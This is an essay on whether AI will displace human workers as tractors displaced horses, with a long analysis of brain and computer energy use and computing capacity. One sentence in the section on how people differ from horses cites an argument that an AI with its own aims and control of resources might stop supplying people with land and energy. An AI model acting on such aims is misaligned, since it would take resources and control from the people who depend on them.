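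By 1900, canals, railways and bicycles had each prompted predictions of the horse's decline, yet there were more horses than ever. A forecaster who relied on that record would have been reassured. In their 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine an economist of the time dismissing the worriers for committing a "lump of equine labor fallacy", the assumption that there is only a fixed amount of work for horses to do. The economist would have been right that the assumption was false, but horses declined anyway. The failed alarms about human work, like those about horses, date from a time when machines could do only some of the tasks.

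### How the tractor replaced the horse

Even the petrol tractor replaced the horse only gradually. The first models, sold from 1902, were nearly as heavy as steam tractors. Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was much smaller and cheap enough to sell in large numbers, but its low body and steel wheels made it unsuitable for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one for ploughing still needed horses for the rest of the year. A 1915 sales booklet for tractors assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

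Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, describe how a series of inventions let tractors take over the jobs of farm horses. The Farmall tractor of 1924 stood high enough off the ground to work among growing crops. Its spinning shaft could drive a towed machine, which made it better than a team of horses for harvesting. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, let tractors haul loads along roads. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for anything. Tractors supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40 per cent in 1930, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960.

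As late as 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and under 5 per cent had only a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode show that the people who invested in horses reacted much sooner than these figures suggest.

Their measure, "Dobbin's q", is the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one from birth. It is named after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of replacing it. When the ratio is below one, a breeder loses money on every foal. The ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding fell with it. From the figures for 1914 to 1960, they estimate that a lasting 10 per cent drop in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent. Most of the breeding states they checked had less than a third as many registered stallions in the mid-1920s as ten years earlier. By 1931 breeders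 were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep the number of horses steady.

Horses live a long time, so farmers kept working the ones they had, and the animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Farmers put most of their new investment into tractors. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the pulling power added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. Few of the displaced animals went to slaughter at first. Inspected meat plants took 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

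If the analogy with horses holds, the number of workers in an occupation is a late indicator of decline, because hiring and training, which correspond to breeding, would fall first. The recent shortage of jobs for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, with no comparable loss among experienced workers, fits that pattern, but it also fits several less dramatic explanations.

Horses and people also differ in how their numbers respond to demand for their work. Breeders adjusted the supply of horses to demand within a few years. Parents do not base decisions about having children on forecasts of the demand for labour, so after a similar fall in demand for human work, the people would still be there but would have no wages.

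### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Mokyr and colleagues expect comparative advantage to keep people in useful work even if machines are better at everything. Comparative advantage applied to horses too, but it didn't keep them in work, and tim h's post gives an example of why.

In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles, so it is five times as productive at ploughing and ten times as productive at hauling. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

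Suppose a farmer has a horse and a tractor, needs to plough 3 acres a day and can sell any spare hauling. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it takes three-fifths of the day and can haul 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor finishes the other two in two-fifths of a day and can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could have hauled itself.

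Comparative advantage has told the farmer which job to give the horse, but not whether to keep it. That depends on a second condition:

10 × the price of a ton-mile > the daily cost of keeping the horse.

If hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, a horse that hauls ten ton-miles a day is worth a dollar a day. A farmer will keep the horse if its upkeep costs 80 cents a day, but not if it costs $1.20. The theory of comparative advantage does not guarantee that a worker's best job is worth as much as it costs to keep the worker alive.

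Tractors made horses cheaper to feed. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland, and at the peak in 1915 the country's horses and mules needed 93 million acres, on top of their pasture. As their numbers fell, farmers used that land to grow other things. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Horses also became cheaper to buy, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915, adjusted for inflation.

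Both changes delayed the tractor, especially in the South. In the states from Kentucky to Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had tractors in 1925, but the price of horses there had already halved in five years because northern farms and cities needed fewer. Olmstead and Rhode found records showing that Caterpillar dealers in California sent the horses they took in part exchange to the South, to reduce the supply near home. Wages could similarly fall in places or occupations that machines have not yet reached, if workers displaced elsewhere come looking for jobs.

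Cheaper feed was not enough to keep horses at work. A reader of tim h's post pointed out that a horse could presumably plough as much as ever, so the value of its work must have fallen faster than its costs. tim h concluded that the explanation was probably the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Tractors did not reduce these costs. Americans spent 792 million hours looking after farm horses and mules in 1944, about 68 hours per animal.

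Suppose half of the horse's daily upkeep of 80 cents goes on feed and half on everything else. Tractors and lorries then halve the price of both feed and hauling. Feed now costs 20 cents and the other costs are still 40, so the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, but the value of its work has fallen from a dollar to 50 cents. The horse used to earn the farmer 20 cents a day and now loses him 10, even though the price of its feed has fallen by the same proportion as the price of its work.

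People may be in a better position than horses here, because AI could reduce the cost of much more than food. tim h accepted that this weakens the analogy and answered with a small model of the economy:

output = A × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3) + B × R

L is the number of workers, K is the equipment they use, and R is equipment that works without people. A is the productivity of workers with their equipment, and B is the productivity of automated equipment. Owners stop supplying workers with tools once the same money would earn more in automation. When they divide equipment this way, the wage is proportional to A^(3/2) ÷ B^(1/2).

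Wages therefore fall unless the productivity of people with tools (A) grows at least a third as fast as that of automation (B). If B grows by 10 per cent a year and A by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in roughly 35 years. Wages here are measured in goods, so the calculation already allows for AI making things cheaper. tim h calls it a toy model, and it has only one product and no work that customers would rather have a person do, but it shows that real wages can fall even as goods get cheaper.

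### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, and that people want some services only from other people. They write that Leontief missed several of these differences, which is unfair to him at least on voting. In 1979 he wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress would have paid to put 20 million of them out to pasture. He proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter hours and supplementing wages with public payments.

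In *The Distribution of Work and Income* (Scientific American, 1982), Leontief also used a prosperous Iowa farming family to show how ownership protects people. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Now machines did most of the work, and the family's labour might earn no more than before, but they lived much better because they owned the machines. Conversable Economist points out that the example omits the roughly nine in ten neighbours who had left farming.

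Most people are more like the neighbours. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally owned no more than about 5 per cent of all wealth, and an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of it in 2014. Their model for spreading ownership is Alaska, where voters set up a fund from oil revenues that pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, too little to live on. A country with far more income from machines could pay more if it chose to.

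Votes and property can replace lost wages, but they don't make anyone's work more valuable, and they depend on people keeping control of governments and courts. Lowenstein uses the horse to describe what might happen if people lost that control. People were fond of horses, but not enough to set aside tens of millions of acres for them indefinitely. An AI with its own aims and command of the world's resources would face the same choice about the land and energy that people need. This argument puts AI in the position of the farmer, where Leontief had human employers, so it needs separate evidence that AI could gain command of those resources.

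The desire for human company bears more directly on work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the common argument that people will always have jobs because human wants are unlimited. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did not help horses. Demand for human workers depends instead on whether customers want something only a person can supply. Audiences go to plays and matches to see people perform, and patients form bonds with their therapists. Horses kept a few jobs for the same reason. A 1999 count found 5.3 million horses in the United States, more than in 1960, almost all of them used for recreation.

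The economist Brian Albrecht develops this reply in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the money they save on something else. Demand for labour disappears only if none of that money reaches a human worker in any supply chain. Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy completely, and that labour receives 30 per cent of what people spend on the rest, such as surgery, elder care and live performance. Labour's share of all income is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent.

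Albrecht is right that a labour share of 4.5 per cent is not zero, but the number of horses hadn't fallen to zero by 1959 either, when 3 million were still on farms. A fall to 4.5 per cent from the roughly two-thirds of income that labour gets now would also be enormous. The economy would have to grow about 15-fold just to keep total pay where it is. It might grow that much, and Albrecht rightly insists that a falling share of income isn't the same as falling pay.

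He has better evidence on where the spending goes. In 1929 most American consumer spending was on goods, and now about two-thirds is on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. According to one study he cites, rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts and price changes account for the rest, which suggests that people want more services as they get richer. In an experiment, people valued a human artwork 44 per cent more if others could not have it, but an AI artwork only 21 per cent more.

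Philip Trammell, an economist whom Albrecht quotes, thinks this preference will not protect labour in the long run, because AI will keep inventing alternatives. Coca-Cola's original drink once had half of the American soft-drink market. Its share is now under 20 per cent because people have so many other drinks to choose from, even though they still like it. Past spending can't settle this disagreement. No machine could provide earlier services, so their growth doesn't show how many customers would have paid extra for a person.

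Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. If an AI system does the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute, and people can specialise in economics. Even university graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes, so it would be surprising if people and AI were closer substitutes.

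The history of the tractor does not support the first half of this. For about twenty years, until the Farmall, tractors were very good at ploughing but unsuitable for weeding among growing crops, which is why so many farms kept both tractors and horses. Olmstead and Rhode call the two imperfect substitutes in the first decades of the tractor's spread. The differences delayed the end of the working horse, but engineers then removed them one at a time. In tim h's example, too, the tractor is five times better at one job and ten times better at the other, and the horse's work can still be worth less than its upkeep. Tabarrok concedes that imperfect substitution doesn't guarantee good wages, because the price of what people produce may fall by more than their output rises.

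His other reason for optimism is that people can use new technology and equipment, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This difference is real, but he overstates it. A canal was equipment, and it made a horse 50 times as productive at hauling. But horses couldn't work with the particular machines that replaced them. People can work with AI today, but whether they will keep adding anything depends on how capable it becomes.

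Tabarrok also expects the growing stock of equipment to raise wages, because both people and AI need equipment to work with. In tim h's model, the extra equipment would not raise wages, because owners would put all of it into automation. The two disagree about whether owners would still have a reason to equip people once machines can work alone. Tabarrok's worst case, which he considers unlikely, is that robots of human-like ability arrive at a moderate price, replace many workers and add little to growth.

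### Steady progress and sudden replacement

The horse also appears in arguments about how fast machines could displace people. *Horses*, a short talk published in December 2025 by Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes two centuries of steady improvement in engines that horses did not notice, followed by a collapse in the number of horses. Jones finds the same pattern in chess, where programs improved steadily for decades and then overtook grandmasters within a few years. In both cases, he says, steady progress led to sudden equivalence. He expects people to have much less time than the two decades he gives horses.

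The reasoning is sound in a simple case. If a machine improves at a constant rate and all workers have about the same ability at the same task, it will be worse than all of them for a long time and then quickly become better than all of them. The more the workers and tasks differ, the longer the overtaking lasts. The strength of Jones's examples therefore depends on how long the overtaking actually took.

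Jones's figures for horses make the fall look faster than it was. He says that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the pulling power of farm animals imply a fall of about 53 per cent between those years. A fall of 90 per cent is about right for 1918 to 1959, a period twice as long. Jones also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after". That would leave 1.75 million, well below the 3 million in the 1959 census.

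From 1918 to 1959 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by an average of about 5 per cent a year. Farming's share of American workers fell at nearly the same rate between the early 1930s and 1982, so the speed of the decline on farms does little to explain why the farmers' children mostly found other work and the horses did not.

City horses are a better example for Jones than the one he uses. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and then by 82 per cent in five years, to 380,000 in 1925. This is probably because most city horses did the same kind of work, pulling loads along streets, so a vehicle that could replace one could replace nearly all of them. Farm horses did many kinds of work, and tractors could do several of them only after new inventions.

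The chess figures have a similar problem. Jones says that programs gained 50 Elo points a year, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90 per cent ten years later. Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts their results. A player who is d points ahead should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. Scoring 90 per cent takes a lead of 382 points, and scoring 10 per cent means being 382 behind. The program therefore has to gain about 763 points, which at 50 a year takes 15 years. In ten years it would gain 500, and the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 90 per cent to 34. The starting point is doubtful as well, since IBM's Deep Blue, a purpose-built supercomputer, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997.

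Fifteen years, though short compared with the history of computer chess, is the time needed to overtake one grandmaster, not people in general. At 50 points a year, a program would take 37 years to get from a weak amateur's rating of 1,000 to a world champion's 2,850. AI Impacts estimated from historical records that chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players, and that Go programs took at least thirty years. It estimated that programs for sorting photographs by what they show took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Being overtaken may have seemed sudden to each player, but the whole process took decades in both board games.

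Jones's most interesting evidence comes from his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later Jones was getting about 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he estimates is a thousandth of his cost. Demand grew more than sevenfold when answers became cheap, just as demand for transport grew with canals and railways, but this time the machine did all the additional work.

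As Jones says, answering questions was only part of his work, and he still had a job. One task in one company is more like the city horse than the farm horse, because the questions were similar enough for one system to handle most of them. An occupation contains more varied tasks, and an economy contains many occupations, so replacing them would take longer at the same rate of progress. The tractor may be a poor guide to how much longer, because each improvement let it do one or two more farm jobs, whereas a new AI model can be better than the last at writing, programming and answering questions at once.

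## Energy comparisons between brains and computers

People who compare brains with computers often start with energy, much as a farmer choosing between a horse and a tractor had to compare the price of oats with the price of petrol. They nearly always cite the human brain's power use of about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Some writers take this figure as proof that machines could think using very little energy, and others as proof that present machines waste energy.

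These claims are compatible, because one is about what is physically possible and the other is about what engineers have built so far. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, argue that AI systems waste energy. They write that brains learn and reason over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use, and they look to biology for the reasons. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) lists several. Only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, while computer chips run continuously and multiply huge tables of numbers even when most of the entries are zero. The brain's wiring is also very short because it runs in three dimensions, and brains don't spend energy on exactness as computers do.

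The same work's claim that neurons use energy only when they fire is too strong. In the figures collected in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016), keeping resting cells electrically charged takes 38 per cent of the brain's energy and firing takes 13 per cent.

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that machine thought could be cheap in a 2024 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He considered what would follow if computers matched the brain's efficiency and a machine could do the work of a top professional on 20 watts.

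The average American price of electricity has been roughly 15 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, for most of this century (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). At that price, electricity for a computer that ran on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, would cost 0.3 to 0.4 cents an hour. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour, about 30,000 times as much.

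Shulman then estimates how much of this thinking the Earth could power.

1. Sunlight brings about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the top of the atmosphere.
2. Capturing 5 per cent of it would provide about a million watts for each of eight billion people, who now use a few thousand watts each at most.
3. At 20 watts apiece, a million watts would run 50,000 brain-equivalents, meaning machines that each do as much as one brain.
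4. A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, which at $100 an hour comes to $876,000.
5. The 50,000 machines would therefore do about $44 billion of skilled work a year for every person alive.

Shulman's own total is over $50 billion. The difference probably comes from rounding, since 5 per cent of the sunlight is really 1.25 million watts a person, which gives $55 billion.

Only some of this is physics.

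| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A brain uses 20 watts | Measurement |
| Sunlight supplies 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | Measurement |
| People capture 5 per cent of it | Assumption about industry, and about how much waste heat the Earth can shed |
| Computers become as efficient as brains | Assumption about hardware |
| Each machine thinks as well as a top professional | Assumption about software |
| An hour of its work is worth $100 | Today's wage for scarce workers |

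The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that thinking is physically possible at that power. This doesn't establish whether or when anyone could build a silicon computer that does the same. Efficient hardware would also need the right program.

The wage is the least realistic input. If 50,000 new professionals became available for every person on Earth, nobody would pay $100 an hour for one. Shulman made a similar point about human computers. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as they did, but that arithmetic isn't worth billions of times their wages. The $44 billion is best read as a measure of the quantity of labor rather than a forecast of anyone's income.

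### One task under several boundaries

The comparison between brains and present machines depends heavily on what counts as part of the worker. The blogger Anand compared the two using GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic office tasks. A typical task takes a person about 6.7 hours, during which the brain uses 135 watt-hours. An AI agent, a program that works through a job in many steps, finishes in about four and a half minutes and uses 50 to 500 watt-hours.

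The energy figure for Anand's agent is an estimate that assumes the job takes 75,000 to 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The published figures closest to a measurement are for single prompts, which use much less energy. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) reports 0.24 watt-hours for Google's median text prompt, 0.34 for OpenAI's average query and an outside estimate of about 0.3. By this estimate, the agent uses as much energy as about 150 to 2,000 ordinary prompts. That is plausible because, as Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026*, agents break a job into many calls to the model, along with searches and checks.

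The table extends the example to other boundaries, treating Anand's range as the energy for the whole data centre.

| What counts | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy the task causes | Under 14 Wh | 50–500 Wh |
| The brain, or the chips | 135 Wh | 20–200 Wh |
| The seated body, or the data centre | 810 Wh | 50–500 Wh |
| Upbringing, or developing the model, as well | 6,600 Wh | 100–1,000 Wh |
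| A share of the whole economy's energy | 130,000 Wh | No good estimate |

The first row is so low for people because the brain uses most of its energy whether or not it is working on a task. According to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), intense concentration raises energy use in the relevant part of the brain by less than 10 per cent. The body figure uses the 120 watts that *Work, Energy, and Power in Humans*, a physics text, gives for someone sitting at rest. The upbringing figure divides the energy used in 80 years at 100 watts, including sleep and retirement, by 40 years of work at 1,800 hours a year. The last row replaces the 100 watts with 2,000, roughly one person's share of humanity's energy use.

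Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs about 2.5 times the power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. The estimate for developing the model is rougher. Ostrovsky estimates that a short chatbot message uses 0.6 watt-hours when a share of development energy is included. This is about twice the figures for answering alone, so the table doubles the agent's energy to account for development.

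The agent uses between about a sixtieth of the person's energy and about 37 times as much, depending on the row. None of the rows includes failed attempts. An agent that produces usable work half the time uses twice the energy per usable result, and an hour a person spends checking the work adds another 120 watt-hours under the body boundary.

Training a modern AI model takes far more energy than raising a person, but a company can spread that energy over any number of copies of the model. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* calculates that 1,000 kilowatt-hours could power a brain for six years, or 64 graphics chips training BERT, an early language model, for 80 hours. Modern models need far more energy. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is what 200 Americans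 use from birth to the age of twenty. Companies also use several times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training.

The right boundary depends on the question. An estimate of how much energy the world would save by giving a task to a machine should count only the extra energy a person uses to do it, because the person will still eat and heat a home. Tractors, by contrast, did save feed, because farmers stopped breeding horses. Employers compare the cost of a machine with a worker's wage, so a comparison of energy use can't show whether the machine is cheap enough to replace the worker, whichever boundary is used.

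### Estimates from a millionth of a watt-hour to a million power stations

Some published estimates differ from Anand's by more than ten orders of magnitude. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), about a trillion times his figure for the brain and within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. He expected efficiency to double every three years, closing the gap in 120 years. Sandberg, replying to him, points out that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years. At that rate the gap would close in about 63 years.

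The highest estimate is from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. Their "Erasi equation" (for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence) is

power needed = brain's power × f × G × s.

One estimate of the power a superintelligent machine would need multiplies four numbers: the power of a human brain (12 watts), how many times more power a computer needs than a brain (2.7 × 10¹³), the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match (eight billion), and the factor by which it must surpass them (3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's). The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, nearly 40 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Surpassing one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. By this estimate, energy needs make superintelligence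 very unlikely on current kinds of hardware.

Nearly all of this comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan started from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, so simulating the 100 billion in a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. They also multiplied by about 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than a living brain. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10⁸, but they mistakenly wrote 9 × 10⁸. Correcting this makes every result about four times smaller, which hardly affects their conclusion.

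The main difficulty is the assumption that a machine must perform as much computation as a detailed brain simulation to be as intelligent as a brain. The argument for this assumption is an analogy with a car and an ox, which must do the same work to pull the same cart the same distance. Physics fixes the useful work needed to pull a cart, but no comparable law fixes the amount of computation needed to write a legal brief, and a program may need much less than a brain does.

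In Sandberg's example, adding up a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 20 watts, the brain uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt computer that takes ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule, about 70 million times less. Brains look extremely wasteful when judged by this task, much as computers do when judged by how they simulate a brain, because each is doing something it was not built to do.

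| What the computer has to do | Computer's energy relative to the brain's |
|---|---|
| Simulate a brain in biological detail (Stiefel and Coggan) | 27 trillion times |
| Match the brain's storage and processing (Krauss) | A trillion times |
| Complete a day's office task (Anand) | 0.4 to 4 times |
| Add up a thousand numbers (from Sandberg's example) | One 70-millionth |

Even people who use the same method can reach very different estimates of the power a computer would need to match the brain. A common method is to guess how many operations the brain performs each second and multiply by the energy a computer needs for each operation. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan were writing, performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 21 megawatts. A 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started as low as 10¹³ operations a second for the brain, which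 would require 125 watts at Frontier's efficiency. Sandberg once used figures as high as 10²⁵ to be on the safe side, which would require 125 trillion watts. He concludes that this method "will give you any answer you want".

Physics sets a minimum energy for computation, but calculating it requires knowing how much computation is done. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer published the principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most roughly 10²² erasures a second. If thinking depends on detailed chemistry at every synapse, the brain's energy use is within a factor of about twenty of the minimum. If all that matters is one yes-or-no decision each time a neuron fires, the brain uses some 100 billion times the minimum.

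A forum post, *Brain Efficiency*, predicts that human-level AI will need roughly as much computing power and data as brains do, because brains are near the limit of efficiency. Sandberg expects AI to use different and possibly much more compressed processes. In his view, the brain's 20 watts is only an upper bound on the power that thinking requires. Anand's example supports Sandberg over Krauss and Stiefel, at least for office work, since an agent that needed even a thousand times the brain's energy would use 135 kilowatt-hours on the task.

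### The power of all chips and all brains

Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, a sixteenth as much. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, a widely used chip from Nvidia.)

A second figure from the same month, about 30 gigawatts, is consistent with the first because it measures the data centres around the same chips. Business Today (2026), citing a Stanford report, gives late-2025 figures of 11.8 gigawatts for the chips and 29.6 for the data centres. Both are capacities, like the horsepower totals for American engines, and actual use is lower.

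Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that data centres' power requirements had been doubling roughly every year. If they doubled again in 2026, the chips now need about 24 gigawatts and the data centres about 60.

| | Machines, late 2025 | Machines, December 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and brains | 12 GW | About 24 GW | 160 GW |
| Data centres and bodies | 30 GW | About 60 GW | 800 GW |

Comparing the power use of data centres with that of human brains counts the machines' cooling but not the humans' hearts and lungs. Machines use about 15 per cent as much power as all human brains when these support systems are excluded on both sides, and about 7 per cent as much as all human bodies when they are included.

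If the power used by chips kept doubling every year, in 2029 it would pass the 160 gigawatts used by human brains. Forecasters disagree about whether that pace will last. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency expects demand to double only once by 2030, which would leave chips well below that level.

The point at which computers use more power than brains would be a poor guide to which does more of the thinking. On the world's farms, machines did most of the work decades before they used most of the energy. Chips are also changing too fast for watts to be a stable measure of what they do. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If power doubled over that year, each watt could support 2.3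 times as much agent work at the end as at the start.

### Wasteful engines that replaced muscle

The history of steam is a reason not to treat energy efficiency as decisive. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, by the economic historian DeLong, gives the share of fuel energy that successive engines turned into work. The figures for people are from *Work, Energy, and Power in Humans*, and the figure for horses is the one used earlier for the hypothetical farm, averaged over all their feed.

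| Engine or animal | Share of fuel or food turned into work |
|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine, about 1750 | 0.5% |
| Watt's steam engine, 1800 | 2% |
| Person shovelling snow | 3% |
| Horse, counting all its feed | 7% |
| Unfit person exercising | 10% |
| Best steam engines, 1850 | 10% |
| Athlete exercising | 20% |
| Best steam engines, 1900 | 20% |
| Typical American fossil-fuel power station today | 40% |

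Newcomen's engine wasted 99.5 per cent of its fuel, but mine owners still bought it to replace horses at the pumps. Most of the early engines worked at coal mines, where fuel was cheap because nobody had to transport it.

To see how cheap it had to be, ignore every cost except fuel and feed. The engine is then the better buy if

price of coal energy ÷ engine's efficiency < price of feed energy ÷ horse's efficiency.

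If an engine is 0.5 per cent efficient and muscle is 7 per cent efficient, a joule of coal has to cost less than a fourteenth as much as a joule of oats for the engine to save money on fuel. With Watt's engine, it has to cost less than two-sevenths as much, and with the best engines of 1850, it could cost more than oats. Greater efficiency therefore greatly expanded where people could afford to use engines, but engines could start replacing muscle while they were still less efficient.

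Engines also delivered a lot of power in one place. Only so many horses can fit around a mine shaft, and they need rest. If a mine flooded faster than its horses could pump, it was worth nothing without an engine, however efficient the horses were.

AI has a similar advantage in speed. Anand's agent finishes its task about 90 times as fast as a person, and an employer can't match that speed by splitting one report among 90 people. When a customer needs an answer in minutes, a machine could be worth using even if it cost more than a person.

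### Hardware as the main cost of machine thought

Fuel was a large part of the cost of running a steam engine, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, built in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Amazon and Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, the capital cost is $7 billion a year. Running the site at full power all year would use about $1.4 billion of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity would therefore be about a sixth of the total, and less if interest and staff were included.

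This comes to $1.38 an hour per H100-equivalent, with $1.14 for the hardware and 24 cents for electricity. Shulman thinks that an H100 performs about as many operations a second as a human brain, though with less memory. On that assumption, the hardware uses nearly 80 times as much power as a brain, about 1,600 watts against 20, but owning and powering it costs about a seventieth of a $100 hourly wage.

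The assumption may well be wrong, but the arithmetic leaves a lot of room for error. An employer could use up to 72 H100-equivalents to replace one such professional before the machines cost more than the wage. Those machines would draw about 113 kilowatts, over 5,000 times the power of a brain. Economically, chips are in a much better position than Newcomen's engine was, because human thinking is so expensive compared with electricity.

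Hardware prices could rise. AI chips already cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply. Shulman answers that at $100 an hour, a worker earns the price of a $30,000 chip in 300 hours, so buyers could pay several times as much and still profit. This argument applies only to jobs that the chip can do.

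Energy matters more for how many machines people can run. A million of those 72-chip machines, running day and night, would work as many hours as about five million people. They would need 113 gigawatts, nearly as much as the 120 gigawatts that American industry used on average in 2025. If each machine needed only the 1,600 watts of a single H100-equivalent, a million of them could do the same work on 1.6 gigawatts.

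Developers are already short of power in some places, even though they can easily afford it. Ostrovsky reports that companies are generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas, because of waits for grid connections. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. If trends continue, training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power station can produce only about 7 gigawatts, though companies could spread the training over several sites.

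More efficient chips would ease the shortage, but total energy consumption could still rise, as Britain's use of coal did when engines improved. DeLong notes that this happens only when demand responds strongly to price, as demand for AI has so far. Ostrovsky finds that the energy needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen quickly, while developers have built larger models, customers have used them more, and total consumption has kept growing.

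## Measuring how much thinking machines do

Thinking has no unit comparable to the joule for physical work. Nobody can convert an hour of a chess player's thinking into an hour of a surgeon's at a fixed rate, and the number of words doesn't measure thinking either, because ten words can hold a shopping list or the main idea of a proof. Anyone who estimates the share of the world's thinking done by machines must therefore choose a substitute measure. Machines overtook people decades ago by one such measure but are still far behind by others.

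### Operations per second

Computing capacity is the easiest quantity to count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Only about 12 to 16 million of them were running, because new chips take time to install. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations (simple additions or multiplications) a second, so 20 million could perform up to about 2 × 10²² a second.

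The figure for brains is much less certain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match one brain. His main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He reasoned that the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, pass on 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, and that a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

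If machine capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years until it matches all brains is

ln(brains' total ÷ machines' total) ÷ ln g.

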